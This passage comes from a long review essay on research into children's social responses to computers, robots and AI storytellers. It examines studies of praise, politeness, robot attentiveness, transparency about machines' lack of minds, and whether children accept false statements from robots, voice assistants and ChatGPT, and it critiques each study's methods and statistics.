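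One explanation Chiasson considers for her results is that there is no effect to find, perhaps because these children had grown up with computers and social cues no longer "fooled" them. Another is that children respond so socially to any computer that praise adds nothing. This would be consistent with the media equation, but her experiments can't test it because they had no human partner for comparison.

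Her second reading is that the effect exists but was too small to reach significance. She points out that nearly all the differences went in the predicted direction. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the same children answered many similar questions, and a slightly more cheerful group would score higher on all of them.

The study's small size is a better argument for this reading. Praised children rated the computer 0.32 points higher than the other children did, a difference of about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). Chiasson had about 20 children in each group, but Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, calculated that a study needs 64 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

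For the same reason, her finding that praise affected adults but not children is shaky. Praise raised adults' opinion of the computer by 0.40 points, only slightly more than the 0.32 points for children. In her own test, the difference between the two groups was far from significant (p = 0.76).

The third possible explanation is that problems with the study hid the effect. The children gave the most positive answer available a third of the time, so there may have been little room for praise or politeness to raise their ratings. They were glad to be out of class and brought friends to see where they were helping with a university project. They may also have wanted to please the experimenter, although she told them that negative answers were fine.

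But high ratings can't be the whole explanation. Children who received no praise rated the computer at 3.78, which left room for the rating to rise by more than a point. In the politeness game, the rating started higher, at 4.03, and still rose by almost half a point.

Other problems may have mattered more. The children worked in pairs in the same room, and some chatted or rushed to keep up with each other. Chiasson also suspected that some were skimming the text, so they may not have responded to the praise because they hadn't read it.

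Praise may have had a modest effect that the study was too small to detect. The figures fit that explanation better than they fit no effect or a ceiling on the ratings, but they do not rule out that praise has no effect on children of this age. They show no sign of the very large effects that the original experiments found in adults.

Chiasson also noted that some participants called the computer "he", and that one said, "I didn't want to hurt its feelings". She doesn't say whether this participant was a child or an adult. If it was a child, the remark fits the third view at least as well as the first, since the child gave the computer's feelings as a reason for being kind.

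### Praise for younger readers

Another experiment on praise had a more positive result. In *Social Presence and Children*, Bracken and Lombard (2004) had a computer give 42 children aged 8 to 10 either praise or neutral feedback. The praised children did better on tests of recall and recognition. In Bracken's 2000 dissertation on the same question, the children read a story and answered multiple-choice questions about it, with feedback after each one. Those who received praise also liked the computer more and rated their own ability higher.

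Chiasson points out a serious flaw in the dissertation's method. The praise filled the screen in large coloured letters on a bright background, while the neutral feedback appeared in small black type in a small window. The display alone could have made children more alert or the game more fun. She also notes that the results supported only four of the dissertation's eleven hypotheses, using a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.1).

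Better memory is also a questionable measure of whether a child treats a computer socially. A child who is praised learns that she is doing well, which may encourage her to concentrate, whether the praise comes from a person or a computer. A gold star can have the same effect without the child treating the star socially.

The difference in age might reconcile the two studies. According to research that Chiasson cites, young children take praise at face value and begin to doubt praise for an easy task only at around eleven. About half of the children in her study were 11 or 12, and their task, suggesting a question for a guessing game, was easy. If they discounted the computer's praise as they would an adult's, the lack of an effect would be consistent with the media equation. Results by age might have shown this, but Chiasson doesn't report them.

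It also means that her results are a poor guide to how a 5-year-old will respond when a storyteller calls her dragon wonderful.

### A cartoon partner and a word called "bungo"

Two studies of conversation, both spoken, included younger children. In *Conversing with children* (Hyde, Kiesler and colleagues, 2014), 69 children aged 4 to 10 talked twice with the same adult, who appeared once as herself on video and once as a cartoon character. The researchers found no difference in how much the children spoke or in how they looked and gestured, even among children who preferred the person.

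Hyde and colleagues suggest that children will interact with an animated character as they would with another person, but the character in their experiment was operated by a person who understood the children and could respond to anything they said. The experiment therefore shows that a cartoon face need not make children talk differently, but it doesn't show how they would talk to a machine. The result fits the second view equally well, because the replies were equally responsive in both conversations.

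In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied influence in the other direction, from machines to people. They had 22 children aged 5 to 10 chat with an animated agent on a tablet while a hidden researcher supplied its replies. The agent told each child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would speed it up. Fourteen children used the word the first time the agent slowed down, and the rest learned to use it after one to three reminders.

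The children then talked with a second agent, with a parent and with an unfamiliar researcher. All three slowed down without mentioning the word. Seventeen of the 22 children (77 per cent) used "bungo" with the second agent, and 13 of 19 (68 per cent) used it with their parent. Only four of 22 (18 per cent) used it with the researcher. When parents tried again at home, 11 of 20 children (55 per cent) still used it.

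The children said the word matter-of-factly to the agents, but most treated it as a game with their parents. One girl turned to her mother with a huge smile and said, "You're not a robot, mama!"

Some children interrupted the second agent as soon as it slowed down, while most waited patiently for the researcher to finish her drawn-out questions. Several grinned or glanced at their parent, so they had probably noticed how oddly she was speaking. This contrast fits poorly with the media equation, because the agent and the researcher were both strangers, and children who applied the same rule to both should have been equally reluctant to hurry them.

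Gambino and colleagues' idea that people learn separate scripts for machines explains this better. The children had learned a command from one machine and tried it on the next. But the first agent had told them that interrupting was fine, and no human stranger had. The researcher also came last and slowed down for only three questions, so the children had fewer chances to use the word with her.

### The adult results thirty years on

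Adults may no longer behave as Reeves and Nass described, which would make the results for children less surprising. The adults in Chiasson's study were not noticeably more polite when they rated a computer on that same computer, and being on a team with the computer made no difference to how many items they changed. She also describes a 2002 Swedish study by Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff in which people rated handheld devices slightly lower when politeness should have raised the ratings.

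Heyselaar repeated the original politeness experiment much more closely. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) describes the procedure in detail, and she followed its scripts with 132 people at a Dutch university, most of them in their early twenties. After a computer taught them, participants rated it either on that same computer or on an identical one in the next room. The computer used no pictures or sound and never called itself "I".

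In the original study, which had ten people in each group, those who rated the computer on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, and the others gave it 4.5. In Heyselaar's version, both groups gave it an average of 5.7. Answers given on the same computer also varied less in the original, but not in her version. She concludes that people no longer treat desktop computers as social actors.

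However, both of her groups gave ratings close to those of the original "polite" group. If people had stopped being polite, one might expect both groups' ratings to be closer to the more candid group's 4.5. Heyselaar suggests that people now assume computers share data, so they may have been polite on both machines in case their answers reached the first one. That would fit the ratings. Comparing ratings from different countries three decades apart is risky, especially as the original study used ten-point scales and Heyselaar's used nine-point ones, but the possibility is worth testing, for example by telling some people that the second computer has no network connection.

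In *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested whether people rate a robot more favourably when it asks for the rating itself, as they should if people are polite to machines. The results did not support this prediction.

Given these two studies, the original effect may never have been as large as it looked. With ten people per group, only a very large difference can reach statistical significance, so small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. Heyselaar's study was large enough to show that a difference as big as the original is very unlikely under the conditions she tested. But it doesn't show whether politeness to computers faded after the 1990s or was always much weaker than the first experiments suggested.

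### Does the effect need a new technology?

Heyselaar prefers the explanation that the effect faded. She argues that the media equation may hold only for "emergent" technology, which people have little experience with so far. The original participants used computers daily, but mainly for word processing and email. A computer that tutored them and commented on its own performance was new to them.

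If she is right, Reeves and Nass's evolutionary explanation is hard to defend, because human brains have not evolved since 1994. An explanation based on learned scripts would be easier to defend, since people can learn new scripts.

Her evidence for this pattern is weak, though. She sorts earlier studies by whether the technology was still new, counting Amazon's Alexa as new in 2020 and robots as no longer new in 2021. Most people had surely come across more smart speakers than robots by then. She also cites a 2018 smartphone study among those that found the effect, but smartphones were no longer new by that time. The robot in Leichtmann and Nitsch's study and the handheld devices in the 2002 study were probably unfamiliar to many participants, yet neither study found the predicted politeness.

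Novelty alone also can't explain why the two groups in the original experiment rated the computer differently depending on where they answered. Both groups used the same new device, so any excitement about it may have raised the ratings in both. To explain the difference, Heyselaar needs her further suggestion that people in the 1990s were more open to the idea that a computer had agency. This moves her account towards the third view, in which people's beliefs about the machine matter.

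Johnson, Gardner and Wiles's experiment on flattery points the opposite way, since the experienced computer users were the more responsive group.

Another possibility is that plain text no longer seems social beside machines that talk. Current systems supply social cues that the old desktops lacked. *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) found that voices from Google and OpenAI slow down to sound polite, often more than people did in a parallel experiment. If so, the media equation could hold for an AI storyteller even if it has failed for the desktop computer. But a voice doesn't always strengthen people's reactions. *Criticism or Praise?* (Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf, 2004) compared spoken and written feedback from a computer and found that written criticism was associated with higher motivation and better recall.

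Recent experiments with chatbots and AI voices have had mixed results. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated an earlier study of chatbots that write in a conversational, humanlike style. The style still made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the earlier study. Heyselaar would expect this, but effects often shrink when researchers repeat a study, whatever the technology.

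In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) found that replies from a language model created more closeness than replies from people, but only when the researchers labelled the model's replies as human. If people responded only to the cues in the text, the label should not have mattered.

Even when people respond socially to an AI voice, they may not do what it suggests. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* describes experiments by Scott-Sharoni in which people liked a humanlike agent better but followed a robotic one more. In one, an AI voice agent gave its opinion on moral questions, such as what to do after a restaurant undercharges you. Scott-Sharoni attributes the result to automation bias, the tendency to think machines are more objective than people. If children have the same bias, making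 a storyteller more humanlike could make them like it more without making them believe it more.

None of these recent studies tested the media equation with young children and an AI voice. What Heyselaar's explanation predicts for such children depends on what "new" means. If the technology has to be new to the individual, a 5-year-old should be polite to an AI storyteller in the first session and less so after a few weeks. Heyselaar cites research in which children learned more from a robot tutor at first but lost this advantage within three weeks. But children could learn less from a robot without becoming less polite to it, and they also get bored with people.

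If people respond socially to a technology only while it is new to society, children born into homes with smart speakers should respond less socially than their parents did, even the first time they use an AI storyteller, because they may never come to assume that anything that talks is a person. If Johnson and Gardner are right that practice makes people respond more automatically, children should become more polite to the storyteller as they use it more.

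Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving children a storytelling app for several months and repeating the politeness test several times during that period. Each time, they should also ask the children what the storyteller can hear and understand, because a child may stop saying "thank you" to it and still be sure that it is listening.

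## Does seeming attentive make a machine more believable to a child?

A child may say that the storyteller is listening without believing anything false it tells her. Attentiveness could lead to over-trust in two steps. The machine's behaviour makes her think that it hears and understands her, and this belief then makes her more willing to accept what it says. Under the media equation, the behaviour could also make her defer to the machine directly, whatever she thinks it is.

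The first Elinor experiment supports the first step, because children thought Elinor more responsive when she really answered them. Researchers have paid much less attention to the second step, from thinking a machine responsive to believing what it says. The experiment closest to this question tested whether children accept a robot's claims more readily when it behaves attentively, but didn't examine whether they thought it was attentive.

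### Two robots and an unfamiliar animal

Breazeal, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Young children treat robots as informants*, introduced 17 children aged 3 to 5 to two furry robots called Green and Yellow, each with a smartphone for a face. Remote operators followed a script and triggered everything the robots said and did, so the experiment, which predates language models, does not test speech recognition.

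The attentive robot looked at whoever was speaking and glanced down at the toys they were discussing. The other robot replayed the attentive robot's actions from the previous child's session at random times, so the two moved about equally often. When the second robot was talking, it looked at the child, but the rest of the time it looked in random directions. The researchers varied whether Green or Yellow was the attentive robot.

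1. The child chose a favourite toy animal and told both robots about it.
2. Each robot described its own favourite, an exotic animal with an invented name. One liked the "loma", which had big antlers and could go for weeks without water.
3. After a break for drawing, the child tried to remember what each robot had said.
4. The experimenter produced another strange animal, said she didn't know its name and asked which robot they should ask. Whichever the child chose, both robots answered. One called it a "capy" and the other a "poba". The experimenter repeated both names and asked what the child thought.

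| Measure | Attentive robot | Other robot |
|---|---|---|
| Children who chose to ask it | 14 (82.4%) | 3 (17.6%) |
| Children who accepted its name for the animal | 11 (64.7%) | 3 (17.6%) |
| Children who recognised its favourite animal | 15 (88.2%) | 16 (94.1%) |
| Average number of stickers children gave it | 2.38 | 2.44 |
| Children who wanted to play with it again "a lot" | 12 | 14 |
| Average time children spent looking at it | 97 seconds | 82 seconds |

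The children's preference for asking the attentive robot is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.013). Their preference for its answer just missed significance (p = 0.057). The second figure excludes three children who gave no answer or insisted on a different name for the animal. Of the 14 who chose between the robots' names, 11 chose the attentive robot's. If one of those 11 had chosen the other robot's name, the p value would have been about 0.18.

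Breazeal and colleagues argue that liking does not explain the children's preference for the attentive robot, because they divided their stickers almost equally between the two robots and were keen to play with both again. They also remembered no more of what the attentive robot had said. Seventeen children are too few to rule out a modest difference in liking or memory, but the figures show no sign of one.

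The two main results are not independent, though. A child who has just chosen to ask Green has a reason to go along with Green's answer, just as people tend to follow directions from someone they chose to ask. The experiment would have tested belief more cleanly if the experimenter had decided which robot to ask, or if both robots had volunteered a name.

The children's own attention may also have played a part. Of the 15 extra seconds children spent looking at the attentive robot, 12 came while the experimenter was speaking. Breazeal and colleagues take this as a sign that children noticed which robot was following the conversation. But the experimenter was also speaking when she asked the child to pick a robot, and a 4-year-old might well pick the robot they are already looking at.

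It's also unclear which robot produced the effect. One that stares at the wall while a child talks about their favourite animal may seem rude or broken. Children may have thought less of it without thinking any better of the attentive robot than of an ordinary one. A third robot that faced forward would have helped to separate these possibilities.

Even if the children preferred the attentive robot because it seemed attentive, they did not over-trust it. Both names were invented and neither robot had been right or wrong before, so there was no false statement to accept. Favouring the attentive robot was sensible, since a speaker who hasn't been following may not know which animal the question is about. The preference would be a problem only if it persisted despite evidence that the attentive robot makes mistakes, which the children in this experiment never saw.

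The researchers also did not ask the children which robot had been listening, or whether either could understand. Breazeal and colleagues suspect that children were sensitive to the difference "outside of any conscious awareness", which would fit the shorter route better than the one through belief. Asking who had been listening would have shown whether the children who noticed the difference were also the ones who accepted the name the attentive robot gave.

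*Learning with Social Robots*, MIT Media Lab's web page about the project, presents the result as firmer than it was. It says that children "believed the contingent robot's answer more often", without mentioning how close the result was, and that they see such robots as "more credible informants!" One question put to 17 children is weak evidence for that claim.

### A livelier voice, and Elinor again

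Many AI storytellers use an expressive voice as a cue, although a voice can be lively with nobody listening, as in a recording. In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*, Kory-Westlund and colleagues (2017) tested how an expressive voice affects children's learning from a robot. Forty-five children with an average age of five heard Tega, the small robot from the nodding experiment, tell a picture-book story about a lost frog. An actress had recorded its lines twice, once with feeling and once in imitation of a flat computer voice. The robot moved identically in both versions. It asked eleven questions during the story and responded to the answers with phrases such as "Good thought", which would fit almost anything a child said.

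The researchers had replaced some easy words in the story with harder ones, such as "crag" for "rock". A child who learns that word has accepted the robot's use of it, so the vocabulary test is this experiment's closest measure of belief. Each child was tested on six words, three of which were in their version of the story. The livelier voice gave no advantage. Children who heard it identified 3.8 words on average, and those who heard the flat voice identified 4.23. However, the flat group had twice as many native English speakers (12 against 6), which could have hidden a small benefit from the livelier voice.

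Children gave the robot nearly the highest possible rating whichever voice it had. But those who heard the expressive voice used more of its phrases when they retold the story to a puppet, an average of 6.7 against 4.5. Among the children who retold it again four to six weeks later, those who had heard the expressive voice also told longer versions, at 169 words against 125. So a social cue can change what children take from a machine without changing how much they say they like it. However, Kory-Westlund and colleagues did not test whether children would accept a fact from the robot with either voice, which is different from repeating its phrases.

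One child wanted to tell another story to Tega rather than to the toucan puppet "because Tega can listen and Toucan is just a puppet". The puppet had appeared to sleep through the whole story, so it was a weak comparison. The child was choosing an audience by whether it listens, which is different from choosing whom to believe.

*AI and the Developing Child*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a much larger study that did include trust among its measures. In it, 240 children aged 3 to 6 watched an episode featuring Elinor and had a conversation with her, a pretended interaction or no interaction. The researchers measured "social-emotional engagement" through trust, enjoyment and closeness, and tested what the children had understood. The conversational group showed "modest but consistent gains" in both engagement and learning.

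This fits the idea that responsiveness increases trust, but the abstract gives no separate result for trust and doesn't specify what the children were trusting Elinor to do. Enjoying the conversation could by itself have raised the combined measure. The abstract also describes the design as "quasi-experimental", which usually means the researchers did not assign children to groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. It would be especially useful to compare trust between the conversational and pretended versions.

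### Telling children that a robot has no mind

Another way to test whether children trust a machine because they think it has a mind is to convince them that it hasn't, and see whether they then trust it less.

Until recently, hardly any studies had tested this. *Child–Robot Relationship Formation* reviewed 86 studies published between 2004 and 2017 and found almost no research on whether children's perceptions of a robot affect how close they feel to it or how far they trust it. There was slightly more evidence on the robot's behaviour. Children tended to trust more responsive robots more, but a robot's remembering earlier sessions or interacting in an emotional way made no difference to trust. So few of the studies had looked at trust that the review draws no general conclusion. It also excluded agents without a physical body, such as a storyteller that is only a voice on a phone.

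*Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports the first of three later experiments from the University of Amsterdam. In this experiment, 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 each spent about twelve minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that an assistant controlled remotely. Nao chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a short fairy tale and danced.

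An experimenter interrupted 14 times. With half the children, she used the interruptions to explain what Nao lacked. After it asked for the child's favourite colour, for instance, she said that robots have no favourites because machines don't like or dislike anything. At that point, the other children heard a remark of the same length about how many colours there are. Nao said the same lines to every child.

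Children who heard the explanations attributed far less to Nao in the way of abilities such as thinking for itself and being happy or angry. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it 1.60, while the other children gave it 3.53. They also trusted it less, at 3.89 against 4.33. Their closeness to it was 3.75 against 3.89, a difference too small to treat as an effect.

So weaker belief in Nao's mind came with lower trust. But the informed children had given up most of that belief and still trusted Nao a good deal, which suggests that their trust depended mainly on something else. Their trust scores also varied much more than those of the other children, so the lesson may have greatly reduced trust in some of them without affecting it in others.

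Even the modest drop may have come from children seeing that Nao was unresponsive, rather than from what they thought about its mind. The experimenter asked them to give it an unexpected answer, such as "pizza", and pointed out that it couldn't reply properly. Later she turned it to face the wrong way, and it carried on regardless. A child who cares only whether a machine takes in what the child says would then have good reason to trust Nao less. Van Straten and colleagues also suggest that children may have felt the robot had been hiding its limitations from them.

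Another problem is that the trust questions didn't measure whether children would believe Nao about whales. Children rated whether they could trust Nao and whether it was trustworthy, honest and able to keep a secret. The question about secrets could even have raised the informed children's trust ratings. The experimenter told them that robots can only say what is in their computer, and a child might conclude from this that her secret was safe.

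In the second experiment, *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either told them itself that it was a machine without human psychological capacities or did not mention this. The children who were told felt less close to the robot and trusted it less. A statistical analysis traced both effects to these children seeing the robot as less humanlike.

This is the most direct support for the idea that children trust a machine more when they attribute a mind to it. It's not conclusive, because the researchers controlled what the robot said, not what the children believed. A robot that lists its own shortcomings may also seem less capable, which could lower both a child's opinion of its mind and her trust in it.

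The third experiment found no such link. In *The wizard and I* (2022), some of the 168 children, aged 7 to 10, could see that a person was operating the robot. These children thought it less autonomous and less humanlike than the others did, but they felt as close to it and trusted it as much. Perhaps seeing an operator lowered their opinion of the robot less than a lecture would have. Or they may have trusted the adult at the controls, in which case questions about the robot would not reveal the change.

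In a University of Amsterdam article (2021), Van Straten concludes from her research that designers may not have to deceive children to get the benefits of a friendship between child and robot, since children may see robots as potential friends even when they know the robots' limitations. She may well be right about friendship, but her conclusion is less reassuring about belief, because none of these experiments checked whether children who knew the truth about a robot were any more careful about believing what it told them.

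### When lessons raise trust

Teaching people how a machine works can also make them trust it more. In *Learning Affects Trust*, Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran two-day online workshops where families from several countries programmed Amazon's Alexa to calculate carbon footprints and discussed how technology affects society. The first survey covered 27 children, aged about 14 on average, and 19 parents. The agents the families built gave programmed replies rather than text from a language model.

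After the programming session, participants who had never learned about AI before were about 0.4 points more confident, on a five-point scale, that such agents give correct information. By the end of the workshops, participants overall also saw Alexa as slightly more of a friend and less of a co-worker. Participants in Western and other rich countries thought Alexa was less competent after they had programmed it, but their trust in it rose slightly over the workshops.

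If that is right, people can think less of a machine's abilities yet trust it more. But the workshops had no control group, and Van Brummelen and colleagues compared many subgroups on many questions, so they would expect a few significant differences by chance. The participants' explanations are more informative. In about a quarter of the written answers, participants indicated that their trust had changed, and the reason they gave most often was learning where the agent's information comes from.

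That is a sound basis for trusting a source more or less, and it does not depend on whether the agent seems attentive. Participants trusted Alexa to be correct more than they trusted their friends or parents, which may be reasonable for questions such as the height of a mountain. Van Brummelen and colleagues leave open whether this was over-trust. Such trust would be less reasonable in a storytelling app that invents its facts. Teenagers who have written a program are also a poor guide to what a 5-year-old would make of the same lesson.

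### A kind robot and a clever one

Most of these studies do not separate a child's belief that a machine means well from her belief that it knows things. *The Minds That Matter* separates them by changing only what children hear about a robot. Children aged 6 to 9 saw pictures of Nao robots that were identical except for colour. The experimenter said that one could understand things with its mind, such as working out how to do something, that another could feel happy, sad or loving in its heart, that a third could feel hunger and pain in its body, and that a fourth could do none of these things.

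In the second of the three studies, 96 children rated each robot from 0 to 3. They were most eager to learn from the "Mind" robot, at 2.02, followed by "Heart" at 1.62, "Body" at 1.51 and the mindless robot at 0.99. They rated the "Heart" robot nicest, at 2.45, compared with 1.94 for the "Mind" robot and 1.56 for the mindless one, which again came last.

Another 48 children heard two robots give different names for an unfamiliar object and had to pick one. Children from about seven and a half sided with the "Mind" robot over the "Heart" robot more often than chance, so they did not treat the nicest robot as the best source of facts. Younger children showed no clear preference. When a separate group chose whose sharing to imitate, neither of these two robots had an advantage.

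This is better evidence of whether children believe what a machine tells them than any of the trust questionnaires, because the children had to decide what an object was called. However, telling a child that a robot can work things out and remember them is close to telling her that it is clever, and she would probably prefer a clever person's word too. The researchers also left the mindless robot out of the naming test, so the results can't show whether a child is more likely to believe a machine with some kind of mind than one with none.

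The children who met Fluffo credited it with understanding and learning more readily than with emotions. If they reasoned like the older children in this study, this would make them more inclined to believe the facts it told them. But they were 5 and 6, younger than the age at which the preference appeared.

Younger children's belief may depend more on warmth. *Shall I Trust You?*, a study of children's trust in a human and a robot partner in a guessing game, found that feelings mattered particularly at age three, and more with the human than with the robot. Children with a secure attachment were more inclined to trust the human, but after losing trust in a partner, they regained it faster with the robot, perhaps because they had no bond with it to damage. If this holds for AI storytellers, a warm manner could lead a 3-year-old to trust one, but perhaps less easily than the same manner would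 in a person.

The review *Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy (RAAT)* describes more direct evidence on over-trust. It reports that Zhang and colleagues found that autistic children who saw a robot as more humanlike were less likely to learn to distrust it. This is only a correlation, and it may not hold for other children. It also suggests a different danger from the one in Breazeal and colleagues' experiment, where attentiveness may have swayed children's choice between two robots they had no other reason to doubt. Believing that the machine has a mind could do more harm later on, by leading a child to keep trusting a storyteller that has already given her reasons to doubt it.

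## Do children accept false statements from machines?

Preschool children tend to stop believing a robot that makes obvious mistakes, which is the best evidence that their trust depends on accuracy. The evidence that children trust machines too much is more limited and comes mostly from older children, but it concerns mistakes much more like those a language model makes.

### Robots that misname familiar things

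In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, Li and Yow (2024) tested 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore. Each child watched either an adult or a robot name familiar objects, and the names were either all correct or all wrong. The same informant then named unfamiliar objects, and Li and Yow recorded whether the child accepted those names.

According to Neuroscience News' *Kids’ Trust in Robots vs Humans*, children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person. Children older than the median age, a little over four and a half, distrusted an inaccurate robot and an inaccurate person about equally, while younger children trusted the inaccurate robot less than the inaccurate person.

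Each child met only one informant, so a child who rejected the name the robot gave was doubting the robot, not just preferring another informant. An experimenter sitting beside the child asked the questions, so that the child wouldn't feel pressure to agree with the informant. At home the storyteller usually asks the questions itself, which might make it harder to disagree with.

The younger children's answers fit the media equation poorly. They gave only the person the benefit of the doubt, perhaps because they assume that grown-ups know what things are called. If they had applied the same social rules to the robot, they should have forgiven it just as readily. Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018, though, and children who have grown up talking to machines may be more forgiving of them.

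In a study by Baumann and colleagues (2023), described in The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?*, 3- and 5-year-olds watched a video of a young woman sitting beside Nao, the small humanoid robot from the Amsterdam experiments. Nao named familiar things correctly, while the woman called a car a book and a cup a dog. Each then gave a different made-up name to objects such as the top of a turkey baster. Five-year-olds were much more likely to use Nao's names than the woman's, while 3-year-olds had no preference.

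The results were similar when a small truck-shaped robot replaced Nao, so a robot evidently did not need a humanlike body for the 5-year-olds to believe it. These children also tended to say that robots have only mechanical parts inside, so a child can apparently know that something is a machine and still believe it over a person who keeps making mistakes.

But the robot was always the accurate one, so 5-year-olds who simply liked robots would have made the same choices. Stower, Kappas and Sommer tested more combinations in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, an online experiment with 111 children aged 3 to 6. The children watched videos in which only the robot, only the human, or both named familiar things correctly. They preferred new names from whichever had been accurate, so accuracy mattered more than any liking for robots. When both had been accurate, they leaned towards the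 robot. According to PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, the robot's novelty may have swayed them.

### A robot that starts to get things wrong

These robots were consistently right or consistently wrong, whereas a storytelling app is more likely to be right for a while and then make a mistake. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, tested this second case with 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults. Each person played eight rounds of an online game with a partner on video, either Nao or a young woman.

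1. The screen showed an unfamiliar object and three made-up names, and the partner said which name it thought was right.
2. The player chose the same name or a different one.
3. A bell or a buzzer told the player whether the choice was right, and arrows on the screen marked the correct and incorrect names.

The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each mistake, some partners said "oops I made a mistake", some also apologised, and some gloated that they had told the player the wrong name. The two kinds of partner and three reactions made six groups of children and six of adults. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the groups, except in round 1, where it compares the two kinds of partner. Someone choosing at random would pick the partner's name 33 per cent of the time.

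| Round | The partner's record so far | Children who chose its name | Adults who chose its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| 6 | Four right, one wrong | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| 7 | Four right, two wrong | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| 8 | Four right, three wrong | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Most children believed their partner before they knew anything about it, and they believed the robot as readily as the woman. They forgave one mistake, but their trust collapsed after the second, fastest when the partner had gloated. So children keep track of accuracy and care whether a wrong answer was an accident.

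However, the children learned of these mistakes only from the buzzer. Most were still following the partner in round 5, when it first gave a wrong name, because nobody can tell by looking at a strange object that it isn't a "koba". An AI storyteller at home has no buzzer, so a child who accepts its first false statement may never learn that it was false.

Older children trusted the partner less than younger ones did, even while it was right. Flanagan and colleagues describe a U-shaped pattern, in which preschoolers and adults trust an inaccurate partner more than 6- and 7-year-olds do. The only clear difference in how far trust fell was between adults (33 percentage points) and 6- and 7-year-olds (45). Adults may be slower to stop trusting a source because they expect most sources to be wrong sometimes. The adults also played unsupervised and had little to lose by guessing badly.

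Unexpectedly, the older children trusted a robot more than a woman when both made the same apology. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that a person's apology can sound like good manners, while a robot's may sound sincere, and perhaps like a promise not to repeat the mistake. This result was exploratory, but it is worrying because the robot continued to be wrong after it apologised. A language model can also apologise fluently and then give an answer that is no more accurate.

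### Voice assistants against teachers and other children

Research on voice assistants and the internet is less consistent. *Why kids don't trust Alexa* (Basu, 2019) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Judith Danovitch and two colleagues gave Chinese children aged 5 to 8 conflicting answers to factual questions. For example, the answer attributed to the internet was that Mars takes 600 days to go round the sun, and the answer attributed to a teacher was 700. The correct figure is 687. The children overwhelmingly believed the teacher. They also preferred other children's answers to the internet's, although they realised their friends knew about as much as they did. Danovitch thinks the internet is too hard for a child to picture. Her son believed a tiny woman called Alexa lived in the kitchen.

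In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, most of the American children aged 4 to 6 preferred to ask a voice assistant their science questions rather than a person, and most sided with its explanations. In one experiment, 143 children chose between the assistant and another child. In a second, 167 chose between the assistant and a teacher.

One of the two sources always gave circular explanations, such as that lights turn on because somebody turned on the switch, while the other gave proper ones, such as that the switch completes a circuit. When the assistant was paired with another child, the quality of its explanations made no clear difference to how many children sided with it. Most children also rated the assistant good at explaining things even when its explanations had been circular, but children were evenly split about a teacher who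 had given circular explanations.

The researchers suggest that children ignore the quality of an assistant's explanations, but their results don't fully support this. Over the five questions in the teacher experiment, support for the assistant did depend on whether its explanations were circular. A circular explanation is also not the same as a false one. And the experimenter asked, "Do you like what Alexa or the child said?", which a child could answer without believing either of them.

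The comparison also favoured the assistant, because the child knew it best, while the teacher and the other child were just pictures. The experimenter read out every explanation, so the preference can't have come from a friendly voice or from replies that fitted what the child had said. It seems to have come from what these children already thought of Alexa, Siri or Google. That could help explain why they differed from the Chinese children, who had judged "the internet" several years earlier.

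Children can also prefer to ask a machine without trusting its answers more than a person's. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues let 30 children aged 5 and 6 choose whether to ask an Amazon Echo or a person in the room about where three obscure animals come from. The children chose the Echo more often. Both then answered, whichever the child had chosen. The Echo was always right and the person always wrong, claiming, for example, that tarsiers come from Alaska and Antarctica. The children showed no significant preference for either answer.

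Wojcik and colleagues conclude that children may not believe what smart devices tell them. But a study of 30 children could easily miss a moderate preference, and the answers leaned slightly towards the Echo. The researchers acknowledge that the children may also have felt awkward about contradicting somebody in front of them. The false statements came from the human, so the experiment can't show what children do when the Echo is wrong. Still, it suggests some caution about Breazeal and colleagues' experiment, where the results were clearer for which robot children chose to ask than for which they chose to believe.

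### ChatGPT's wrong answers

Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, tested whether children could spot a language model's real mistakes. In two workshops, ScienceStars and CompuJam, 26 middle-school girls saw screenshots of five ChatGPT answers, three of which were wrong, and marked each one as correct, incorrect or unsure. The girls were well above the usual age for storytelling apps.

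| Wrong answer | ScienceStars: called it correct | CompuJam: called it correct |
|---|---|---|
| The product of two five-digit numbers | 36% | 67% |
| A list of seven research papers | 58% | 50% |
| Steps for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs | 79% | 67% |

Overall, 59 per cent of the girls' judgements accepted a wrong answer, even though the girls had just talked about ChatGPT's biases and the point of the game was to decide whether each answer was right.

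Many of their reasons concerned how the answers looked. The Google Docs instructions seemed right because they came in numbered steps, and the list of papers because it had dates and plausible titles. The multiplication answer included working, which one girl described as "the process of normal multiplication". Solyst and colleagues point out that such working may be unrelated to how ChatGPT reached its answer. Some girls also reasoned that a computer should be able to do what a calculator does.

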